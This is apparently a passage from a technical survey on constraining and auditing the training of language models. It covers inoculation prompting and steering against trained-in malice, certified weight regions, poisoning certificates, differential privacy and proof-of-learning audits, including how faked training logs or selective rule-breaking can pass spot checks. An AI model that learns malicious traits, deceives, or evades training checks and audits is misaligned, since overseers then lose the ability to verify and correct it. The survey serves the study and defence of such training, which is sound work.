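Other prompts can still bring out the trained behaviour. Tan and colleagues brought back broad misalignment with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that mentioned only the security of the model's code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measures the same weakness in a variant that uses an invented token. Without any cue, the model's misalignment scores on two sets of questions were 0.21 and 0.17. A system prompt that mentioned quarantine raised them to 0.51 and 0.37, and mentions of a sandbox or a simulation also raised them.

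Whether a prompt has this effect depends on more than its wording. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor was how closely a prompt's internal representation resembled that of the training prompts. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. As a remedy, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes adding the request only to examples that show the unwanted trait, and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or contrary prompts.

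Inoculation therefore resembles gradient routing without the final step of deleting the module that holds the trait. The model may learn the trait but tie it to a context, and a developer can't ensure that the context never occurs.

### Steering and prompting compared

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on malicious answers, and another language model scored its later answers for evil from 0 to 100. They steered with ε = 2 at layer 20 of 28, and for inoculation prompting they picked one of three prompts at random for each example.

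To set the strengths fairly, they also wrote the malicious answers in capitals and measured how much of this harmless habit survived.

| Training | Evil score | Answers in capitals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4 |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8 |

Neither method was very selective at these strengths, since each blocked about half of the harmless habit. Stronger settings almost eliminated the evil answers but blocked the capitals too. On milder malicious data, both methods kept the evil score at 2 or below, compared with 34.3 without a defence.

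The content of the added vector or prompt mattered. Adding a random vector of the same length left 98% of the undefended evil score, and adding prompts that stated irrelevant facts left 97%. Prompts asking for flattery left between 12.1 and 84.0 points, so some requests for a different trait did help. Much of the remaining evil disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training.

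Steering and prompting differed most in models that already had the trait. Grant and colleagues made a model strongly malicious, then continued training it on malicious data. Steering lowered its final score by 61.0 points relative to undefended training, while prompting lowered it by only 0.7. A single fixed prompt did better than three alternating ones. In a model that started at 34.3, single prompts reduced the score by 8.7 points on average, whereas steering reduced it to 2.1.

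The gradients help to explain this difference. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between the trait vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. Before training, the cosine averaged 0.012 with no defence, so the data pushed the model towards the trait. Prompting reduced it to 0.002, so the push nearly disappeared. Steering made it negative, at −0.021, as ε = 2 does in the two-number model.

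Steering at this strength raised the average loss on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.97 nats per token, so it can't work by making the data less surprising. Prompting lowered the loss to 3.36. The two-number model predicts the rise under steering. At a = b = 0, the trait's share of the loss is ½(ε − 1)², which is smallest at ε = 1, where the gradient for b changes sign. A larger ε raises the loss again and makes training push b down. In Qwen, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and the cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75.

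The size of the gradient shift did not predict how well a defence worked. Steering shifted the gradient more than prompting did in all nine combinations of trait and model that Grant and colleagues plotted. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 0.9 with prompting and 55.8 with steering.

### Forcing or removing part of the gradient

Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient directly, without adding a vector to the forward pass. Let g be the direction in which gradient descent would move an activation, and let s = g·v be its component along the trait vector, scaled to length 1. At every layer and token, they replaced g in one of three ways:

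- To remove the component, they used g − sv.
- To force it against the trait, they used g − sv − |s|v.
- To force it towards the trait, they used g − sv + |s|v.

For g = (1, 2) and v = (0, 1), these give (1, 0), (1, −2) and (1, 2). The table shows evil scores after one pass through the malicious data. The last two rows combine the change with a defence.

| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced against trait | Forced towards trait |
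|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |

The sign of this component affects what the model learns. Forcing the component towards the trait produced an evil score of 97.7 even on harmless data, although many answers were incoherent. The same changes along a random direction made almost no difference to an undefended model.

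Removing the component directly tests a step constraint in activation space. Without another defence it failed, and the model became as malicious as before even though no layer received a gradient along v. Removal weakened steering but didn't eliminate its effect, so steering must also work through other parts of the gradient. Removal didn't change the effect of prompting.

One reason for the failure is that training changes weights, not activations. For a single token, an update moves the activation by approximately η·JJᵀg, where η is the step size and J contains the derivative of each activation entry with respect to each weight. Suppose v = (0, 1), removing the component along v has reduced g to (1, 0), and JJᵀ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The activation then moves by approximately η(1, 0.5), which still has a component along v. Gradients at other tokens also move the activation.

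The model may also be able to express malice without using v. At most about 8% of the squared size of steering's change to the gradient lay along the trait vector, so most of the change was in other directions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation matters more. It also used a direction chosen before training, so it is weaker evidence against Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning, which recomputes its forbidden directions.

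Forcing the component against the trait worked for one pass but not for longer. In the two-number model with a step size of 0.1, each forced update lowers b by 0.1 × |b − 1|. The gap between b and 1 grows by 10% per step, so b is about −116 after 50 steps. Ordinary steering avoids this because its gradient is zero at b = 1 − ε.

Qwen behaved similarly. Over three passes, forcing drove the average activation along the trait vector from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model's answers became incoherent. With ordinary steering, the value settled at −30.2. Steering with ε = 100 caused the same collapse as forcing, so preventative steering needs a moderate strength to stay stable.

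These experiments trained LoRA adapters on one 7-billion-parameter model and studied mainly one trait. Two of the four researchers work at Goodfire, which develops tools for interpreting neural networks. Goodfire also helped fund the study and had already taken a public position on gradient projection.

### Goodfire's case against opposing the gradient

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) claims that projecting a concept out of the gradient eventually fails, because the model will learn a new way to express the concept if the data require it. Its example is a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate. According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning to talk like a pirate.

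The essay includes no measurements to support this claim. Grant and colleagues' removal test is consistent with it, but they didn't check whether the model had developed a new representation of malice. The pirate case also differs from safety training in that every pirate example rewards the trait, whereas a customer's harmless data may not require a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Goodfire's alternative, intentional design, is to examine what each example would change and then choose which changes the model learns. One rough way to examine these changes is to take each feature of a sparse autoencoder and multiply its activation by the inner product of its vector with the gradient. In the pirate example, this separates the contributions of mathematics, pirate speech and incidental habits such as an encouraging tone. The training method should then remove the incentive to learn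 the unwanted part instead of blocking its gradient. Goodfire lists concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and gradient routing among its inspirations.

The company has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability tools can control training. Its most detailed test so far gave mixed results. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a public set of preferred and rejected answers, with models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They describe steering and inoculation prompting as ways of "explaining away" a concept. Under a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the relative probability of answers with reward r by exp(r/β), or 2.72 if the trait earns a reward of β. If a prompt or vector already makes those answers 2.72 times as likely, the weights do not need to change.

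Data filtering and reward shaping also apply this idea, but outside the forward pass. Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept score from the reward, which changes the objective.

Bhalla and colleagues first planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data, and all four methods reduced them, though filtering single tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits. Existing problems in the data were harder to correct:

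- When they targeted one formatting habit, such as bold type, most methods also changed others, such as tables and emoji.
- Training on Dolci made models comply with more harmful requests. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and reward shaping worked best.
- Of four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, only the invention of web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically reliable amount.

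Their first attempt at steering also ran into the problem that Goodfire had attributed to projection. They steered the preferred answers to strengthen refusals, but the trained models then responded less to the refusal vector. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the models learned to work around the intervention because some of the data trained them to comply. Steering the rejected answers, where the data discouraged refusals, worked better. So whether an intervention opposes the gradient can depend on whether it alters the preferred or the rejected answers, not only on whether it adds or deletes a vector.

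### Patterning

Patterning, another of Goodfire's inspirations, changes the training data to produce a chosen internal structure. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, measure how properties of a network respond when one kind of data becomes slightly more common. If dh lists small changes in the data weights and dμ the resulting changes in the measured properties, then dμ = χ·dh, where the matrix χ holds the measured responses. To obtain a desired change, they reverse the calculation:

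dh = χ†·dμ

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest suitable change in the data. Suppose the first kind of data raises two properties by 2 and 1 per unit of weight, and the second kind raises only the second property, by 1. To raise the first property by 1 and leave the second alone, the developer increases the weight on the first kind by 0.5 and reduces the weight on the second kind by 0.5.

In a language model with 3 million weights, Wang and Murfet used this method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, which helps a network continue repeated sequences. In another experiment, small networks classified strings of brackets. They could fit the training data perfectly with either of two algorithms, one that checks that the brackets nest properly and one that only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Re-weighting the examples changed how many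 of the trained networks used each algorithm.

This method uses the data, rather than a path constraint, to select among solutions that fit equally well. The theory assumes that gradient descent favours the same solutions as Bayesian inference. Mingard and colleagues' comparison with randomly drawn networks supports this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The method also needs a measurable property that distinguishes the wanted solution, and re-weighting can't change that property if none of the available data affects it.

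## Regions of weight space with a proof attached

Restricting training to a region of weight space can guarantee that the trained model has a desired property, if someone first proves that every weight setting in the region has it. Such a proof is called a certificate. The guarantee holds whatever path training takes inside the region. Training prompts, steering vectors and re-weighted datasets come with no proof of how the trained model will behave.

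Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current weights w₀ and satisfies:

average of φ(w, input, label) ≤ δ for every w in T

A lower score φ means better performance. For example, a wrong answer might score 1 and a right one 0. The average is taken over the task the model has already learned, and δ is the highest average score the developer will accept. The region that contains only w₀ qualifies if the current model meets this limit, but it permits no learning, so the aim is to find the largest region that qualifies.

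### Building the box and training inside it

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a shape. Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so the experiments use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit.
2. Bound the network's output over the box. Interval bound propagation works through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, given the limits on the weights and the range of values from the layer before. If the lowest possible score for the right class still beats the highest possible score for every other class, all networks in the box classify that example correctly. This takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary forward pass.
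3. Enlarge the box while the bound holds. The Lagrangian method maximises the size of the box subject to the required accuracy, with a smooth substitute for accuracy because accuracy itself has no useful gradient. Because it can overshoot, the researchers save several boxes along the way and then compute the true certified accuracy of each.
4. Clip every later update to the box. Any weight that has passed one of its limits returns to that limit, which is the projection step of projected gradient descent.

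Suppose training has brought the two-weight model to (0.5, 0.5), where it outputs 1 on the input (1, 1), and the developer wants that output never to fall below 0.6. If x may move by up to r in either direction and y by up to s, the weights stay in a box where the lowest output is 1 − r − s, so r + s can be at most 0.4. The box with the largest area has r = s = 0.2 and keeps both weights between 0.3 and 0.7. Training on new data with a target output of −5 for the same input can then lower the weights only to (0.3, 0.3), where the output is exactly 0.6.

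The box also excludes good solutions. If the new example is the input (1, −1) with target 1, the weights (1, 0) fit it and still output 1 on (1, 1). Clipping stops training at (0.7, 0.3), where the output on the new input is 0.4.

### What the guarantee covers

The certificate holds for any training algorithm and any new data, even data chosen maliciously, because it covers every point in the box and clipping always puts the weights inside the box. Unlike a projected gradient, clipping still works with Adam, because it acts on the weights after the optimiser's update. Clipping once at the end of training would give the same guarantee, but clipping at every step lets the other weights adjust to the limits. As with a KL penalty, the developer can't impose clipping on people who fine-tune published weights. The certificate also doesn't guarantee good performance on the new task.

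The developer can measure the score only on a finite set of examples, which may be easier than the task as a whole. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin. For a certified accuracy measured on N independent examples, the true accuracy is, with confidence 1 − β, at least the measured value minus:

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 95% confidence, the margin is 12.2 percentage points for 100 examples, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000. Without the margin, a developer could certify a very large box on a single test example, which would guarantee almost nothing.

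The formula is valid for a box chosen before anyone looks at the examples. The paper specifies a held-out set, but its pseudocode computes the box from the model's training examples. A strict guarantee would need fresh examples for the final check.

If the model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later weights must stay in the intersection of all the boxes. If one task allows a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 and the next allows 0.6 to 1.0, only 0.6 to 0.7 remains. The intersection tends to shrink as tasks are added, and training stops when it is empty. Developers who keep examples from earlier tasks can avoid this by computing a new box around the current weights.

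### Why large networks leave little room

A linear score is the sum of each weight times its input. Suppose every input is 1 and the score is 1 above the threshold for the right answer. If each of n weights can move by up to r, the score can fall by n·r in the worst case. The largest permitted r is therefore 1/n, which is 1/3 for 3 weights and 0.0001 for 10,000.

The worst case requires all 10,000 weights to move in the harmful direction at once. A movement that raises half the weights and lowers the other half by the same amount leaves the score unchanged, however large it is. A box limits each weight separately, so it can't permit such combinations without also permitting the harmful one. Scaling down the inputs lets each weight move further. If the list of 10,000 inputs has length 1 instead of 100, each input is 0.01 and each weight may move by 0.01.

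The largest box is also not the most useful. With two inputs of 1 and 0.01 and the same margin of 1, the limits r and s on the two weights must satisfy r + 0.01s ≤ 1. The area is largest at r = 0.5 and s = 50, so almost all the room goes to a weight that hardly affects the output. Similarly, in the experiments, the boxes were still growing after 1,000 rounds of optimisation, but those that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to the method widening the limits on unimportant weights while holding the important ones almost fixed.

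Depth makes the bounds looser still, because interval arithmetic does not account for two quantities depending on the same weight. Suppose a neuron's value equals a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer subtracts that value from a copy of itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, so uncertainty in an early layer widens the final bounds most. In a deep network, the early layers can be effectively frozen.

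### Experiments up to foundation models

In the tests on handwritten digits, the box covered every weight of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. The network learned the ten digits in five pairs, and in the hardest version it had to choose among all the digits seen so far. The constraint severely limited learning in that version, where accuracy on the second pair was 20% with an ordinary box. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. Results varied widely between the 15 runs. The guarantee for the first pair holds without a sample of the future task, but the network often needed one to learn anything useful inside the box.

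Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain gradient descent. Computing the box took 13 of those seconds.

For colour photographs, the researchers trained a whole ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first pair of classes. They then trained only the classifier at its end, and the box covered only that classifier.

The experiments with foundation models left the models unchanged. Five embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained a single linear layer on those numbers to recognise hate speech. OpenAI's model produces 3,072 numbers per text, so a layer that separates two classes has about 6,000 weights. The researchers certified the layer's balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, on Jigsaw, a large set of labelled comments. They then fine-tuned the layer on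 five other hate-speech datasets, clipping its weights to the box.

A similar test moved a sentiment classifier from English to other languages. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report useful lower bounds on accuracy in the original task. They also report slightly worse performance than an Elastic Weight Consolidation baseline on some new datasets and no loss on others. They present these results as charts.

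They describe this as the first evidence that formal guarantees of preserved alignment are possible in practical systems based on language models. That reading is generous, because the certificate covers only how often a small classifier gives the right label and does not cover the text a language model writes. A developer could in principle compute a valid box for a whole language model, but with interval bounds it would probably be too small for useful training.

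### InterContiNet and SafeAdapt

InterContiNet, which Wołczyk and colleagues introduced in 2022, had already trained networks inside boxes of weights. It works in the opposite direction, starting with a large box that may be unsafe and shrinking it until the accuracy requirement holds, so it looks for any valid box rather than the largest. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who developed the newer method, report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapse to almost nothing and that keeping the procedure stable required learning rates from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. In their digit test, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, 52 of them for the box.

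*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the newer method to reinforcement learning, where a test set collected from one policy may miss situations that an updated policy would reach. The method therefore requires a function that marks every unsafe action in every state. The program uses it to list all the states with at least one unsafe action, which leaves no sampling error because the list is complete. It then certifies a box of weights within which the agent's most probable action is safe in each of those states.

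The bound they use requires the total probability of a state's M safe actions to exceed M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, for example, the total must exceed 2/3. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/3, while every unsafe action is below 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. This condition is stricter than necessary, since a safe action can be the most probable one even when the total is too low.

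In the game Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The researchers trained it on one layout, fine-tuned it with PPO on another and then tested it again on the first. The table gives averages over ten runs on a 4-by-4 grid.

| Method | Old layout: risky states with a safe choice | Old layout: safe episodes | New layout: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 88% | 10% | 100% |
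| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On an 8-by-8 grid, SafeAdapt still preserved safety in every risky state, but its success on the new layout fell to 88%, while the other two methods again reached 100%. In a second game, where the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt kept perfect safety on the old task, but its reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The certificate didn't prevent this drop because it protected only the property the researchers had specified.

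The networks were tiny, with roughly 5,600 weights in Frozen Lake and 73,000 in the apple game. The method also assumes the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas language models usually sample tokens at random. Above all, nobody can list every prompt a language model might receive and mark every unsafe reply. Anisimov and colleagues acknowledge that their version is limited to problems with a finite list of states and actions.

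### Bounding every path that altered data could cause

A certificate can also describe where training could end up without confining it to a chosen region. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes a box that contains every final weight setting training could reach if someone had altered the data within stated limits. It then bounds the behaviour of all the networks in that box. If they all give the same answer to a question, no alteration within those limits could have changed that answer.

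Their algorithm, Abstract Gradient Training, begins with a box of zero width at the starting weights. At every step it bounds each example's gradient over all the weights in the current box, assumes that the n most damaging examples in the batch have been altered, and updates the limits:

new lower limit = old lower limit − step size × highest possible gradient

new upper limit = old upper limit − step size × lowest possible gradient

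Suppose a model has a single weight w and trains on a batch of ten examples with target 1, using the loss ½(w − target)². An attacker may change one target by up to 0.5, so the average target lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first update puts w between 0.095 and 0.105. After the second update, the algorithm gives an interval from 0.1795 to 0.2005, although training can only reach weights from 0.1805 to 0.1995.

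The gap between the computed interval and the true one grows because a high weight also has a high gradient, which pulls it back, while interval arithmetic combines the highest weight with the lowest gradient. After 50 steps, the computed interval is about 11.6 wide and the true one is 0.1 wide. Sosnin and colleagues therefore needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to get meaningful results. They report that the algorithm typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

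If an attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the gradients of those examples can be arbitrarily large, so the box can be too. The method then has to constrain training itself, by clipping every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Inserting n examples can then change any entry of the summed gradient by at most nκ.

The experiments scaled up to PilotNet, a convolutional network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Its original version has about 250,000 weights, and the researchers fine-tuned only the dense layers at its end. In another test, they fine-tuned the dense layer of a small network on retinal scans to teach it to recognise a rare disease, which made up half of each batch. Once an attacker could mislabel about 20% of those scans, the guaranteed accuracy was no better than the accuracy before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits with altered labels, an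 older method that splits the data among 3,000 separately trained models gave guarantees at least as good in every setting, but needed 3,000 times the storage.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the approach to removing training examples and to privacy. They also describe an exact version that writes the whole training run as one optimisation problem and so tracks how the weights depend on one another. This problem is NP-hard in general and needs a copy of all the weights for every training step, so they develop approximations that consider a few steps at a time. All their certificates assume that the starting weights, the order of the examples and the settings of the run stay the same.

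### Differentially private training

Differential privacy gives a guarantee about the influence of single examples without computing a box. It compares two datasets A and B that differ in one example. Sosnin and colleagues state the usual definition, which requires a randomised training procedure to satisfy the following condition for every set S of possible results:

P(result from A is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from B is in S) + δ

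The number ε limits how much one example can change the probability of any result, and δ (unrelated to the test-score limit above) allows a small probability of failure. For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so adding one text to the training data can raise the probability that the model has a certain property from 1% to at most about 7.4%, plus δ.

The standard training method, DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes gradient descent in two ways. It shortens every example's gradient gᵢ to a length of at most C, and it adds random noise to their sum:

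new weights = old weights − (step size / batch size) × (Σ gᵢ·min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Adding or removing an example can therefore shift the sum by at most 1 in length, and noise of comparable size hides the shift. The noise in each entry is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.

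An example may still slightly affect the updates from many batches, so an accounting procedure adds up the possible leakage over all steps to give ε and δ for the run. The standard proof assumes an observer sees every intermediate checkpoint, so the guarantee covers the whole training path. Later training can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected examples again.

This method scales to large networks because the proof requires a bound only on the length of one vector, not on what the network computes. That bound, C, is the same for two weights as for a billion. The noise, however, gets longer as the number of weights grows. With σ = C = 1 and a billion weights, its length is about 31,600, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to a length of at most 1,000. Developers therefore need very large batches, and for a given amount of computation they do better with a smaller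 model than they would otherwise choose.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of training passages and detected no tendency to continue them from memory. VaultGemma performed well below Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and Google put it roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier, such as the largest version of GPT-2.

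VaultGemma shows that a language model can have a guarantee covering its whole training path, at least for a property that concerns influence. The guarantee also limits what an attacker can achieve by planting a single sequence, but it weakens quickly when several sequences teach the same thing. For five sequences, the factor e² becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which rules out very little. This is unavoidable, since a model that learned nothing from repeated evidence would be useless. It also means that a private model can learn to deceive if deception is common in its training text. A proof of honesty would need a definition of honest answers and a bound on the network's output over all the inputs that matter, rather than a limit on gradient length. So far, the box methods can provide such output bounds only for small networks or single layers.

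## Checking that a training run obeyed its constraint

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee holds only if Google's code limited the length of every example's gradient and added the noise. The published weights don't show whether it did, so outsiders have to trust Google's account of the run. Most path constraints have this problem. It only partly applies to certificates about behaviour, because anyone with the finished weights can check whether they lie inside the certified box.

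Obeying a constraint also doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour, as researchers found when they froze the weights that refusals depend on. A verifier therefore needs evidence that the run obeyed the constraint and separate evidence that the model behaves as intended.

### What the finished weights show

A verifier with the starting and final weights can calculate the norm of every matrix, the distance between the two sets of weights and the rank of the change in each matrix, and can see which layers stayed the same. Checking a limit on KL divergence takes more work, because the verifier has to run both models on the prompts that the limit covers.

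The verifier must also know that the starting weights are the real ones. Otherwise, the developer could claim after the run to have started from weights close to the final ones. The developer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the starting weights before training. The hash is a short fingerprint of the file, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

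A developer can learn little from the final weights about the path training took. When the two-weight model trains on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with target 1, it ends at (1, 0) whether or not the developer freezes y at 0. If y is free and the two inputs alternate, the updates lead from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0), (0.28, 0.08) and (0.36, 0), so y repeatedly leaves 0 and returns.

Different data can also lead to the same weights. Training from (0, 0) on the input (1, 1) with target 1 ends at (0.5, 0.5), and so does training on the input (2, 2) with target 2.

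| Kind of rule | What the starting and final weights show | What else a full check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Region: each matrix keeps a fixed norm | Whether the rule holds at the end | The weights after every step |
| Step: a layer stays frozen | Whether the layer ended where it began | The updates themselves |
| Budget: total distance is at most B | Whether the final model is within B | Nothing, unless the limit applies throughout the run |
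| Signal: certain data or text has no influence | Almost nothing | The data, the inputs to the reward and the code |

### Re-running part of the run

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check the route in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer keeps a log of the run, and a verifier repeats parts of the computation. They designed it for owners who want to prove that they trained a model, and for customers who pay others to train one. The same log can show whether a developer followed a path constraint:

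1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, together with the data, settings and random seeds used between them. The developer publishes a fingerprint of each item.
2. After training, the verifier chooses some segments at random.
3. The developer hands over the records for those segments, and the verifier compares them with the fingerprints.
4. The verifier re-runs each segment under the stated rule and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint.

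*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition for a valid log. If w(i) is a saved checkpoint, x(i) the data used after it, g the training rule and d a measure of distance, then every segment must satisfy:

d(w(i+1), g(w(i), x(i))) ≤ ε

Suppose a developer claims to have frozen the weight y while training the two-weight model on the input (1, 1) with target 1. One saved checkpoint is (0.1, 0). Re-running the next step with y frozen gives (0.19, 0). If the developer let both weights move, the next saved checkpoint is (0.19, 0.09), which is 0.09 away from the re-run result. This exceeds the tolerance ε of 0.001, so the run fails the check.

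The log takes a lot of storage. Re-running a segment requires the weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. For a model with 1 billion weights at four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes 12 GB, so 1,000 checkpoints take 12 TB. Longer segments reduce storage, but each check then takes more computation.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction q of the segments breaks the rule, m random checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m.

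| Segments that break the rule | Found by 100 checks | Found by 300 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | Almost 100% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| A single one in a million | 0.01% | 0.03% | 950,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of bad segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. Three hundred checks would take 0.03% of the original computation in a run of a million equal segments. Random checks therefore need little computation to detect that a developer routinely broke a rule, but they will almost certainly miss a single violation.

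These figures assume that the verifier chooses the segments after the developer has published the fingerprints. A developer who knows the choice in advance can obey the constraint only in those segments. The figures also assume that a check recognises every violation it meets, which is difficult because even an honest developer's log fails to match exactly.

### Why honest re-runs disagree

Computers store most of the numbers used in training with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

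A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary with the type of chip, the number of chips and the timing of each calculation. Two runs of the same training can therefore differ in their last digits even if nobody cheated, and later updates can magnify the difference. In reinforcement learning, a tiny difference can change which token the model samples, which may change the rest of the answer. A verifier can avoid this by re-running only the update on the recorded answers, but must then check separately that the model could have produced those answers and that the rewards are right.

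The tolerance ε is there so that logs of honest training runs pass. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out, a valid log then shows only that each checkpoint is a plausible result of the previous one. Small deviations can also add up. With a tolerance of 0.001 and 1,000 segments, deviations in a consistent direction could move the weights by a distance of 1 and still pass every check, if the rest of training didn't pull the weights back.

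One remedy is to use identical chips and software that fixes the order of every sum, but this usually slows training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh developed another in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes with more digits than the result needs and rounds after each intermediate calculation, which removes most differences between chips. Differences can remain when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, at three decimals 0.12349999 rounds to 0.123, but 0.12350001 rounds to 0.124. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, with models of up to 117 million weights.

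Exact reproduction makes it much easier to settle disputes. In one scheme, the client accepts the trained model unless an auditor who has repeated the run reports a different result. If one does, the two sides compare fingerprints at the midpoint of the run, then keep halving the interval until they find the first step where they disagree. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. A referee then has to re-run only the disputed step, although the auditor still has to repeat the entire run.

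### From plausible logs to proofs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) sets two requirements for proof-of-learning schemes. Checking a log must take less computation and storage than producing it honestly, and faking one must take more. It also reports that a developer could fake a log that passed the original checks using fewer resources than honest training. A passing log is therefore weaker evidence that the developer did not cheat than that they did not make a mistake.

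Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Their protocol requires the developer to commit to the random seed in advance, so that it can't try many seeds and report a convenient one. It also tests whether the model fits recent examples better than others, as models temporarily do. If the log lists a batch as used just before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should have an unusually low loss on it. Their procedures caught every attack then known in the proof-of-learning literature. The test of recent examples is better at confirming that the declared data were used than at showing that no other data were used, which is usually what a signal constraint requires.

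Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a tolerance. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) defines a proof of training for a public learning algorithm T, which takes a dataset D and random choices J and produces a model M. The developer publishes a sealed record, called a commitment, of the data, the random choices and the model, and can't alter it afterwards. The proof is sound if no feasible computation has more than a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts when M did not come from T(D, J). If the proof is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing else about the data or the weights.

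If T includes a frozen layer, a clipping step or a projection, the proof covers that constraint at every step, so even one violation in a million steps would be detected. The proof ties the model to a sealed dataset D, but the developer needs an additional proof that D contains no forbidden data. In reinforcement learning, a complete proof would also have to cover the model's own answers and the reward calculation.

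Proving how a large model was trained still takes a great deal of computation. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, generated a proof of training for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each update on a batch of 16 images, although checking it took well under a second. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 updates would take 104 days, and VaultGemma has 100 times as many weights as the classifier.

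Hardware attestation needs far less computation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about which software it has loaded. Nvidia has supported this since its H100 chip, when used with a protected mode of the computer's main processor. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Attestation and cryptographic proofs can confirm which code ran, but not that the code implements the intended rule, so they don't reveal errors in the code that break the rule. The known violations of one important signal constraint came from such errors or from confusion about the rule, not from forged records.

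### Accidental grading of the chain of thought

OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that automated graders do not receive the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident.

Anthropic had made similar errors before the one that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought. Redwood Research describes an earlier one in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In the still older Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and a developer can't check for violations of a rule it hasn't settled on.

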